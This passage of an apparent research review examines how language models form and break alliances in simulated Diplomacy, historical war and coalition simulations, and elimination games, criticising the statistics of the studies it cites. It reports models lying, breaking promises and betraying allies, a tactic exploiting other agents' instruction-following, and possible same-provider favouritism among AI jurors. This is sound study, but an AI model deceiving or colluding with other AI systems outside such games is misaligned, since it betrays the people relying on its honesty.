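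By this measure, o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when it had a large military, while Kimi-K2 was much less popular. But two powers might call each other allies without ever helping each other, and the labels within a pair often differ. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in over 40% of its relationships, and Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one in about 40%. A more informative measure would count the turns in which both powers choose "ally" and at least one supports the other's units.

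### Did messages hold o3 back?

Because o3 was popular but scored little more than Kimi-K2, Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendships had made o3 less likely to take territory from allies. They reran the benchmark without messages, and o3's lead grew. The intervals and the last row below are rough calculations from the published p-values.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value | 95% interval |
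|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| With messages | 0.65 | 0.79 | −4.1 to 5.4 |
| Difference between the two leads | 2.45 | about 0.4 | −3.0 to 7.9 |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that messages reduced o3's lead, even though the first p-value is below 0.05 and the second isn't. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 200 games per model in each condition, ten times as many as Duffy and colleagues ran. At their prices, o3's 200 games with messages would cost about $2,500.

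Even if the difference is real, o3's loyalty is only one possible explanation. Messages may have helped Kimi-K2, which could use them to threaten weaker opponents. Messages also lengthen the prompt, and Duffy and colleagues found that models' orders fail more often as prompts grow. For the games without messages, the researchers report only the gap between the two models. Each model's score in those games would show whether o3 did worse with messages or Kimi-K2 did better. To test for loyalty directly, one could count how often o3 passed up an undefended center belonging to a power it had labelled an ally.

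### Replaying one moment

Full games use a lot of text and vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues also saved single positions and replayed one phase from each between 30 and 120 times. This uses about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games.

They used the method to test persuasion. In the saved position, every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to win the others over with a particular tactic, such as reasoning, apologizing or lying, and ran each tactic 20 times. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Apologies and lies worked markedly better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. A tactic that exploited the recipients' tendency to obey instructions produced the largest shifts, but this result is more relevant to security than to diplomacy.

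Any improvement on "enemy" counted as a success, even if the recipient still called Turkey unfriendly. The test also ended with the negotiations, so it can't show whether anyone stopped attacking Turkey. Letting the powers submit one set of orders after the talks would have tested this with little extra work.

### Promises that are easy to keep

To measure promise-keeping, Duffy and colleagues returned to full games, with eight for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o found promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35%, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51%.

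| Broken promises, by type | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| To defend or not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support units | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues infer from this pattern that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of their promises, because the models mostly kept the promises that restricted them least. But passivity and incompetence would produce the same pattern. A model that always held its position would keep every promise of neutrality and break every promise of support. Many models, especially the smaller ones, held in over half of their orders and often got support orders wrong.

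The first two rows are therefore better evidence of betrayal, since a player usually has to act to break those promises. Most of the gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini is in these rows. Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini, so the gap isn't mainly due to Kimi-K2 making riskier promises.

Three copies of GPT-4o, run at different temperatures, agreed 84% of the time when judging 50 messages. Copies of one model can share the same mistakes, so the judging needs a better check. There is also no human baseline for how often promises are broken, because Wongkamjan and colleagues counted people's broken commitments per message rather than per promise.

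In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, withdraw two armies. Italy complied, but France later invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire. Russia kept attacking, and Turkey eventually agreed to disband its last unit and passed on information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. But Kimi-K2 was in a dominant position in the first game and under attack in the second, so it may have been responding to its position rather than to its opponent's strength. Swapping the opponents in the same two positions would help to settle this.

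### How people and models negotiate

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of messages rather than the promises in them. They distinguished eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. They used the language model Qwen3-8B to label the messages in 4,000 human games. On a test set of 128 messages, the models they tried agreed moderately well with three experts' labels, and better than crowd workers did.

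Players who used any of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the most strongly correlated tactic accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. A program that predicted gains from the tactics was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

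Active players send more messages of every kind, so the researchers also controlled for length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still positively associated with gains, but the associations for reassurance and sharing information became negative. These signs are hard to interpret because the formula also lets each tactic's effect vary with length. Eventual winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of centers, most clearly at five or six centers. This doesn't show that talking wins games, because a player with a promising attack has more to discuss, and a committed player may both write more and plan better.

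To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies. They measured how often each model used each tactic per sentence and how far these rates were from the human ones. The 24-billion-parameter Magistral was closest, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was furthest. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less often than people did. Training on 18,420 human messages from successful phases brought the models closer to the human rates.

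A model can match the human average and still apologize at the wrong moments. The models never played the game, so the study can't show whether more humanlike messages win more allies. The eight tactics also don't include threats or proposals to attack another player together, which are probably the most important messages for studying coalitions.

### Coalition language during training

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did look for such messages in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy by reinforcement learning. To see how its language changed, they ran the transcripts through a second model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activity into features, which often match recognizable ideas. They then checked which features became more active as training went on.

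The agent increasingly described alliances in terms of shared enemies and of "us" and "them". It proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence, issued more ultimatums and adopted the persona of an emperor. Summaries written by other language models also indicated a growing focus on fighting Germany.

Yan and colleagues tested these findings by asking volunteers which of two passages came from later in training. Volunteers were right 48% of the time without a hint.

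| Hint about what increased | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Spheres of influence | 100% |
| Focus on fighting Germany | 89% |
| Ultimatums | 80% |
| Coalitions against shared enemies | 75% |
| Offers of reciprocal exchange | 46% |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | 33% |
| Deceptive diplomacy | 25% |

The 18 hints received only 277 responses, about 15 each. For a hint about something that increased, the researchers picked a late passage that contained it, so a volunteer could choose correctly even if such passages were just as common early in training. The correlation with training time is better evidence of a change, but it comes from a single successful run.

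It is also unclear why coalition language increased. The agent earned 1 point for each center it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent while units were moving, so 50 messages earned as much as capturing a center. It learned to send duplicates, so some of the extra coalition talk may be padding. Yan and colleagues don't report whether the agent and its supposed allies supported each other's units more often.

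The researchers tested whether the new habits help by describing ten of them to an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 and ten games per condition, but their figures give that p-value only with 20 games per condition. With ten, it would be about 0.05. Since they added all ten habits at once, the test can't show whether coalition-building in particular caused the gain.

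### The exhibition games

Many people know about language models playing Diplomacy from games that Duffy streamed in June 2025 at the technology publication Every. Eighteen models took part, seven at a time. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes o3 as a schemer and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* recounts a game in which o3 led a coalition to stop Germany while secretly protecting Germany, and then won.

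These are anecdotes from games meant to entertain. In *AI Diplomacy*, the launch announcement on Product Hunt, the developers call seeing whether a model could lie and betray "the cherry on top". A model that plays many games will probably produce some spectacular betrayals, and we don't know how often o3 had the same chance to betray and didn't.

The later measurements neither confirm nor refute the story about o3. Duffy and colleagues didn't count its promises, and its good relations with other powers could have come from either skilful deception or being a decent ally.

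The story about Claude has slightly more support. As models gained supply centers, they generally came to label the other powers as enemies, but Claude Opus 4 did not. These are still only labels the models chose, and the promise counts left out Claude too. Duffy also led the benchmark study, so it isn't an independent check on Every's account.

### Games with 2026 models

Newer models don't necessarily play well. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4 played Austria and typically finished with four centers, one more than it started with. It came close to elimination in 27% of games. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* puts Gemini 3 Pro first among 15 models at 60%, with o3 at 58%, but doesn't explain how it calculated the scores.

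In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. In the 11 control games, the agent playing Han, the smallest state, held its position in 44.3% of its orders and supported another player in only 3.9%, or about 9 of 228. Han looks peaceable by these figures, but it also seems to have given its neighbours hardly any military help. A more powerful state might have behaved differently.

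Chan also changed the text that Han reflected on before giving orders. Han never won, but different states came to dominate. Yan won 7 of the 11 control games. Qin won 5 of the 10 games in which Han consulted Tarot cards and none of the 10 in which it consulted the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination.

Chan's experiment doesn't establish that one weak player's prompt reshaped all the alliances on the board. Each condition was a single series of games, and all seven agents carried memories from one game to the next, so an early victory could have influenced every game that followed. Chan would need to run several fresh series per condition to show that the prompt made the difference.

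## Comparing simulated alliances with real wars and governments

In some simulations, language models play the countries or parties in a real case, and researchers check whether the real alliances form. Games of Diplomacy aren't expected to reproduce the alliances of 1914, even though the map is based on Europe before the First World War. A simulation of a real case can predict who allies with whom, reproduce the terms they agree on, or reproduce the process that led to the agreement. Each of these should be judged separately, and a simulation that starts with the real partners can't predict who allies with whom.

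### Eight countries in 1914

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, simulated the outbreak of the First World War with agents for Britain, France, the German Empire, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. The simulation works as follows:

1. Each agent receives a profile of its country's leadership, military, resources, history, main policy and public morale.
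2. All the agents learn of a triggering event, an assassination in Austria-Hungary.
3. In each round, an agent considers its potential allies and enemies, answers requests and chooses from a fixed list of actions. It can wait, mobilize, declare war, send messages, and make or break alliances and treaties.
4. A second agent checks for errors, such as accepting an alliance that nobody has offered.
5. A program records wars, alliances and treaties, and reminds each agent of the ones it knows about.
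6. After round six, the researchers compare the outcome with history.

Hua and colleagues changed names and some facts to make the history harder to recall. Britain became Country B, Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines", and the murdered archduke became a king.

In all seven runs with GPT-4, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with Serbia. But these pairs can combine into different camps, and in one run Britain and France joined Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia. France and Germany went to war in five runs, but Britain and Germany did so in only one.

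Reproducing these alliances was also less of a prediction because some of them predated the war. The simulation starts with no alliances, but Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since 1894. The Ottoman Empire and the United States were less committed in 1914, and GPT-4 was less reliable about both. The simulation leaves out Italy, which had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary but later fought against them.

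### A perfect score for having no allies

Hua and colleagues report an alliance accuracy of 77.78 for GPT-4, 60.69 for Claude 2 and 43.28 for GPT-3.5. These look like percentages but aren't. The researchers put all countries linked by alliances into one group, then measure the mutual information between the simulated and historical groupings:

$$I=\sum_{s,h}\frac{n_{sh}}{8}\ln\frac{8\,n_{sh}}{n_s\,n_h}.$$

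Here $n_s$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of countries in a simulated group and a historical group, and $n_{sh}$ is the number in both. The historical groups are Britain, France, Russia and Serbia; Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire; and the United States alone. A perfect match gives 0.9743. In a separate test where the models replayed history, all three scored 97.43, so the reported accuracy appears to be the formula's value times 100.

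| Simulated grouping | Score |
|---|---|
| The historical groups | 97.4 |
| No alliances at all | 97.4 |
| The historical groups, but the United States joins Britain's side | 66.2 |
| Britain and France with Germany and Austria-Hungary, Russia with Serbia, the other two alone | 62.8 |

The score penalizes wrong alliances but not missing ones, so Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored worse than a simulation in which no countries allied. A better measure would count how many pairs of countries the simulation correctly puts on the same side or on different sides.

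Comparing the agents with a simpler method would also help. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) describes a landscape model, which uses no language model and searches for the division into two camps that best keeps friendly countries together and hostile ones apart. Its best division of Europe matched the camps of the Second World War except for Portugal and Poland. Its second-best division put the Soviet Union against everyone else.

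### Changing the trigger and the profiles

Hua and colleagues also ran counterfactual versions with GPT-4, three times for each trigger.

| Trigger | Runs that led to war |
|---|---|
| Nothing special happens | 0 of 3 |
| A British ship sinks in a clash with Germany | 1 of 3 |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia fight over a strait | 2 of 3 |

Even in runs without a triggering event, Britain, France, Russia and Serbia formed one alliance, Germany and Austria-Hungary formed another, and all eight countries had mobilized by the fifth round. The researchers conclude that a major war was bound to occur eventually, which is hard to accept when none of these runs ended in war. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Agents encouraged to be aggressive declared war in the first round, while those told to be cautious declared no wars in ten rounds.

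The agents seem to have followed the grudges and aims in their profiles much more than the military figures. Tripling France's army or cutting Germany's to a third made no clear difference to when they went to war. But when the researchers deleted the two countries' shared history, they no longer fought each other directly. When the profile gave the American public more patriotic confidence, or gave its government a desire for influence, the United States sought alliances with Britain and France in the first round of every run.

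### Memory or reasoning

The main doubt about WarAgent is that a model may recognize the war and recall who fought whom. WarAgent replaced country names with letters, but the countries were still easy to identify. Each letter was the country's real initial, and the United States kept its own name. Country B, which stood for Britain, was described as a small island with a large empire and the world's strongest navy.

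In one of two tests for recall, Hua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the war never happened. Its simulations still ended in a general war, which they take as evidence against recall. But before this training, GPT-3.5's simulations had included wars between Britain and Russia and between Serbia and the United States, so it probably wasn't recalling much to begin with. They didn't run this test on GPT-4, which had produced the convincing alliances.

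Second, they restored the real names and told the agents to replicate history. All three models then produced the correct alliances by the second round. This suggests that the agents were not simply replaying history in the disguised runs, which varied and contained mistakes. However, the researchers changed the names and the instructions together, so we can't tell how much the disguise contributed to the difference. Running the real names with the original instructions would have separated the two effects.

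Asking the model to name the war is a direct way to check whether it recognizes it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) applies this method to business texts, asking a model to guess the masked company and date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks what a model recalls about a company on a particular date. A model that recognizes Country G as Germany could still reason about Germany's interests, but predicting the correct alliance would then be weak evidence that it did.

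Altered facts provide a stronger test if they point away from the real outcome. The change to the American profile doesn't point away from it, because the United States did fight alongside Britain and France from 1917. If the profiles instead gave Britain a bitter dispute with France and a long friendship with Germany, and Britain still chose France, the model would probably be relying on memory of the real war.

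Telling a model to forget is much less reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and others came later. If the instruction had worked, the models would have predicted both groups equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap, and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Reasoning models showed larger gaps, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned events from 2023 onward. Reading an agent's explanation for an alliance therefore can't rule out that the agent was recalling what happened.

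Unfamiliar cases, such as invented countries or conflicts that began after training ended, avoid the problem. Another option is a model that has never read about the war. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on English texts from 1700 to 1913. It may be too weak to negotiate, since it answered only 43% of the questions on an easy science test, compared with 77% for a small modern model. Such a model can also contain later knowledge. Luo and colleagues report that a similar model with a 1930 cutoff correctly identified the American president in 1936. Even with no later knowledge, a 1913 model could have read about the alliances that already existed, so its most informative choices would be those it made for the Ottoman Empire and the United States, which belonged to none of them.

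### Newer simulations with several states

Most simulations from 2025 and 2026 with three or more states are not about how states choose allies. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), for example, eight models play six roles in the dispute over Greenland. NATO already exists, and one question is whether its members will restrain the United States. All eight models became more aggressive when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility.

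Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that students received in crisis exercises, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% in the second. The students are a useful baseline, but the comparison covers all actions together and doesn't score the choice of allies separately.

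Other designs leave even less room for alliances. The six anonymized nations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) interact over 14 turns, but the study measures military strikes. In the three-state version of the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), each state can only attack or do nothing. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model would have a state join others against a rising power or side with that power, but the model answers alone, with no other players. Rerunning WarAgent with current models, a better scoring method and altered profiles would therefore be worthwhile.

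### Predicting the terms of a coalition

Government coalitions are easier to study in detail, because parties publish manifestos before an election and often publish an agreement afterwards. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) used such documents from Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal between 2011 and 2013. In each country, they took the two parties that had governed together, so the simulation tested only the terms of the agreement, not the choice of partners.

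For each of about 18,800 manifesto statements, the task was to predict whether the final agreement included it, partly included it or left it out. Two agents discussed a statement for up to three rounds, and could support it, oppose it, reword it or offer a concession. The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight however common each one is, and has a maximum of 100. With GPT-3.5, the results for individual parties ranged from 36 to 53. The table shows averages over the 12 parties.

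| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Negotiation with a set list of actions | 46.5 |
| Open negotiation | 46.3 |
| One model predicts the label, with no negotiation | 45.7 |

Simulating the negotiation thus added almost nothing, even though the agents in the first row received feedback based on how closely their results matched the real agreement. GPT-4 also assigned the labels that were treated as correct, and no human checked them, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between two models. These GPT-3.5 results are weak evidence about current models, but a newer study should include the same comparison with a model that doesn't negotiate.

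### Flanders after the 2019 election

*Digital Pantheon* simulates the talks between N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019. Here too, the coalition's members were fixed in advance. The agents negotiated 22 policy topics in each of three runs.

Ordinary language models are bad at playing partisans because their training rewards agreeable, balanced answers. The problem also affected the formateur, the agent that led the talks and drafted the agreement. In early tests, an ordinary model in this role favoured moderate parties even when it had information about each party's voting power.

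The researchers trained a version of Gemma 3 for each party in two stages. They first turned manifesto passages into questions from citizens and answers in the party's voice, and trained the model to give those answers. The model then spoke as the party but could still revert to neutral answers under pressure. In the second stage, they trained it to prefer each party answer over a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each agent could also look up relevant passages from its manifesto.

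The researchers say the training produced faithful partisans, but they didn't compare complete negotiations with and without it, so we don't know how much it improved the final agreement.

Another model, Qwen3.6, traced each clause back through the parties' opening statements to their manifestos. It then judged whether at least part of the clause appeared in the real agreement.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | At least partly in the real agreement |
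|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, unchanged | 43.7% | 53% |
| A manifesto, but weakened | 13.7% | 47% |
| Several manifesto positions combined | 13.7% | 59% |
| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 41% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 25% |

Overall, 9.9% of the clauses were fully present in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. Many of the absent clauses contained made-up budgets, deadlines or institutions. One promised to spend 1.15% of national product on education, a figure that came from neither the manifestos nor the opening statements.

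Tracing is useful because it identifies the clauses most likely to be fabricated. Whether the negotiation helped predict the agreement is less clear. In Moghimifar and colleagues' data, about 59% of the original manifesto statements appeared at least partly in the real agreements, without any simulation. That figure isn't fairly comparable with the 46% for Flanders, because the countries and judging models differ, but it shows why the Flanders study needs a baseline. Copying clauses at random from the three manifestos might have done just as well.

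The percentages also measure how much of the simulated agreement appeared in the real one, but not how much of the real agreement the simulation found. An agent could therefore score well by making only a few safe promises. Gemma 3 may also have recalled the real agreement from its training data, because the agreement was public years before the model existed.

The researchers also scored each party's influence by how many of its manifesto positions survived. N-VA received 40.0%, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%, the same order as their seat counts. This is not a strong result, because N-VA's trained model also wrote the draft as formateur and had information about each party's voting power. Making another party's model the formateur would show how much of N-VA's lead came from writing the draft.

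### Who governs, and how they agreed

To predict who governs, a simulation would have to include the parties that ended up in opposition. In a simulation of Flanders, the agents would have to form a government without Vlaams Belang, which finished second in 2019. Voters' own predictions are a reasonable standard for this task. Fortunato, Lee and Stevenson (2026), in *How Voters Predict Coalition Bargaining Outcomes*, found that many voters can form sensible expectations about coalitions from a few simple cues. If agents did no better than voters with the same cues, there would be little reason to simulate the talks to predict who governs.

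The process is the hardest part to check. Clause tracing shows how the agents in *Digital Pantheon* reached their agreement, but not whether the real parties reached theirs the same way. In WarAgent, the researchers judged whether each country's moves were plausible, which is a weak test because many sequences could seem plausible. Arnold, Cross and colleagues note in *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems* that the minutes of policy negotiations may stay closed for about 25 years. The cases with open archives are therefore mostly old ones, which models are more likely to know from training. Researchers could avoid this by running a simulation before real coalition talks begin and publishing its predictions. They could check the predicted partners and terms within months, but might have to wait decades to check the process.

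## Tracking voting blocs in elimination and social deduction games

Records of real coalition talks may stay closed for decades, but in games between language models, researchers can log every private message and secret vote. They can then look for voting blocs, sets of players who repeatedly vote together.

In an elimination game, players vote each other out until only a few remain, and they are free to choose their allies. In a social deduction game such as Werewolf, the rules secretly assign players to teams, and most players don't know who is on their side. A player who identifies its teammates hasn't formed a coalition, because the rules had already put them on the same team. Social deduction games can therefore show how well teammates coordinate and how well others detect them, but only elimination games can show which allies models choose and when they abandon those allies.

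### The votes in one game

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games, modelled on the television show *Survivor*, among 49 language models. Seven different models play each game under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, players talk privately in pairs, address the whole group and vote secretly to remove someone. The player with the most votes is out, and ties are broken at random. The five eliminated players then form a jury and choose the winner from the last two.

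Murphy ranks the models by skill and leaves it to later work to determine whether clusters of collaborators emerge. But the votes in the paper's excerpts from one game are enough to show how a bloc could be measured. The table lists each player's vote, with labels shortened to their first letter. A question mark means the excerpts don't give the vote.

| Round | Players left | X's vote | P's vote | Z's vote | Q's vote | F's vote | Eliminated |
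|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | W | F | W | H | ? | W |
| 2 | 6 | Q | Q | H | H | H | H |
| 3 | 5 | Q | Q | Q | X | Z | Q |
| 4 | 4 | F | F | ? | out | ? | F |
| 5 | 3 | Z | Z | ? | out | out | Z |

F's vote in round 2 is inferred. Q received three of the six votes but survived, so H must have received the other three and lost the tiebreak. H couldn't vote for itself, so it must have voted for Q, and F must have voted for H. In round 3, F accused X, P and Z of having voted together against Q. F was wrong about Z, so players' accounts of who is in a bloc are not a reliable substitute for the votes.

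X and P voted for the same player in four of the five rounds. If two of $n$ players vote at random, and neither can vote for itself, the probability that they choose the same target is

$$\frac{n-2}{(n-1)^2}.$$

If X and P each voted at random for someone other than themselves, the chance that they would pick the same target is 14% with seven players and rises to 25% with three. They would be expected to agree about once in five rounds, and the probability of their agreeing in all of the last four is about 1 in 600.

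That makes the bloc look more certain than it is. X and P had agreed not to vote for each other, so each had only $n-2$ possible targets, which raises the probability of agreement to $1/(n-2)$. If they had kept that pact from round 2 and otherwise voted at random, they would have agreed in all four rounds with probability $1/24$. Their last joint vote is not evidence of a bloc, since Z was the only target left. A seven-player game also has 21 pairs, and the pair that agreed most often will usually look suspicious.

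Some targets are also obvious to everyone. In round 3, three of the five players voted for Q, so three of the ten pairs agreed. A better baseline would keep each round's vote totals, randomly reassign the votes among the players who could have cast them, and record the longest run of joint votes by any pair. Repeating this many times would show how often a run of four appears without a bloc.

Even a run that beats this baseline doesn't show that the players coordinated, because two models may judge speeches by the same standard. In its messages, P told the others that it and X had "explicitly aligned on a simple trigger" for their votes. This is good evidence of coordination, even though P denied being in a voting bloc.

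The bloc of X and P lasted four rounds and was intact when the eliminations ended. The alliance between X and Z is harder to classify. In round 1, they agreed not to vote for each other and to choose the same target, and both voted for W. They split in round 2, voted together in round 3, and in round 5 X helped to eliminate Z. Only three players were left by then, so X had to vote for either Z or P, and it had pacts with both. The vote shows which ally X preferred, but it shouldn't count as a voluntary betrayal. To measure who breaks blocs, researchers should count only rounds in which a player could have voted for someone outside its alliances.

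### Promises before a vote

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) checked players' statements against their votes in 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. Six different models play each game until three are left. In Survivor, a jury then decides the winner. In Dead Last, eliminating a player takes a strict majority, and the three survivors divide 100 points only if they all propose the same split.

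The language model Qwen3.8-27B searched 4,769 speeches for declarations of alliance with a named player and calls for a joint vote against a named player. An alliance counted as kept if the speaker's next vote was not against the ally, and a call counted as kept if the speaker voted against the named player. The labels seem fairly reliable, since replacing the model with another, or with fixed sentence patterns, changed the rates of kept alliances and kept calls by no more than 2 percentage points.

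| Model | Alliances kept | Alliances checked | Calls kept | Calls checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 322 | 92% | 319 |
| Gemma3-27B | 92% | 75 | 89% | 257 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 80 | 88% | 106 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91% | 74 | 88% | 170 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 21 | 81% | 170 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 103 | 87% | 289 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 23 | 86% | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 46 | 62% | 175 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% | 18 | 82% | 182 |
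| Gemma3-4B | 79% | 34 | 59% | 137 |
| Random votes | 73% | | 25% | |

Keeping an alliance only requires not voting for the ally, so a random voter would do it 80% of the time when six players are left and 67% of the time when four are. GPT-5-mini's 98% is well above that, but GPT-4o's 83% comes from keeping about 19 of 23 alliances, which could easily be chance. The rates for joint calls are better evidence because a random voter rarely keeps one.

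A high rate may not mean much loyalty for other reasons too. These games have only three eliminations, so players have few chances to turn on each other. The check covers only the next vote, so an alliance that ends one round later still counts as kept. A cautious model can also choose its target before declaring an alliance with someone else. Since each player has one vote, a model that declares three alliances before a vote can break only one of them, so its rate is at least 67%.

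These rates also can't be compared directly with those for promises in Diplomacy, which are often harder to keep. A better way to measure loyalty would be to follow each alliance until one member leaves the game and count how often either member votes against the other when another target is available.

### Who follows a call

After a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the others' votes went to that target, compared with 24% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who was eliminated 69% of the time.

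Some of those votes might have gone to the same target anyway, since a sensible caller names someone who is already unpopular. He and colleagues also replayed the Survivor games without the discussion phase, and the share of votes cast for the eliminated player fell from 78% to 62%. Random voting would give 55%, so most of the agreement above chance depended on discussion.

Removing the discussion also removed the reasoning that models wrote out before voting, which could itself explain the results. The researchers tested this only in Werewolves, where they gave models a private turn to reason instead. The villagers recovered little of what they had lost, so other players' messages probably matter more than the extra reasoning. A direct test in Survivor would change the name in a call to vote someone out, replay the vote and count how many votes switched to the new name.

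A successful call produces a majority for one vote. To identify a bloc, researchers would also need to check whether the same players followed the same caller in the next round. Strong models switched to another player's call when their own lost support, which is sensible play but suggests that some majorities are only temporary.

### Turning on a private partner

*Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, measures betrayal more broadly. Its "buddy betrayal" rate is how often a model betrays someone it has chatted with privately. Eight models play until two remain, and a jury of the eliminated players decides between them. Before each vote, everyone makes a short public statement and ranks the others as potential partners. The game then pairs players to exchange private messages.

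However, two players may chat privately without agreeing on anything. The rate also depends on how long a model survives. A random voter would vote against a given partner one time in seven in the first round, but half the time when three players are left. Good players reach late rounds more often, so they could appear more treacherous even if they were no more willing than others to break a pact. Counting only explicit pacts and comparing each vote with the chance rate for its round would correct both problems.

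The game's logs contain betrayals. In one message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calls a player its closest ally and says it has to end their alliance because that player is too strong to face in the final. But the message comes from a selection of entertaining quotes, so it doesn't show how often models reason that way.

lechmazur also ran a version with public statements only. Comparing how often pairs vote together in the two versions would show how much private talks contribute to blocs. A successor, the Buyout Game, adds money transfers between players, which could show whether allies also pay each other for support.

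### Jurors and finalists from the same company

Agents may also vote alike without any agreement. In Agent Island, Murphy tested whether jurors favour a finalist from their own provider, the company that made the model. In finals between models from different providers, jurors who shared a finalist's provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than other jurors (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8).

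| Finalist's provider | Extra support from its own jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Others | 3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but only OpenAI's interval excludes zero. The Google and xAI estimates are too uncertain to tell apart from Anthropic's. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is more convincing, at roughly three times its standard error.

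The comparison probably exaggerates jurors' preference for models from their own provider a little. When an OpenAI model faces a Google model, it compares OpenAI jurors with all other jurors, including any Google jurors, who may favour the Google model. Comparing OpenAI jurors only with jurors from neither company would give a smaller gap.

Deliberate loyalty seems unlikely to be the main explanation. The names were hidden, so a juror would have had to recognize a related model from its writing and then decide to help it. Shared taste is a simpler explanation, since models from one company probably have similar training and so may write similar speeches and find the same arguments persuasive. Similar models may also ally more easily during the game, and jurors may then reward their former partners. The analysis adjusts for how popular each provider's finalists were overall, but not for the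 strength of individual models.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the final speeches to new jurors who hadn't played. If the preference remained, it couldn't depend on alliances made during the game. To test whether the wording mattered, they could have another model rewrite the speeches in a uniform style. They could also ask jurors to guess each finalist's provider, since jurors can't be deliberately loyal to a provider unless they can identify its models better than chance.

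All of these results come from games in which the models receive no reward for winning. Murphy warns that they might behave differently if they were rewarded.

### Teams assigned by the rules

The best recent evidence of language models working in secret teams comes from the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The evil players know each other and win if they protect their leader, the Demon, from execution. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, won about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier.

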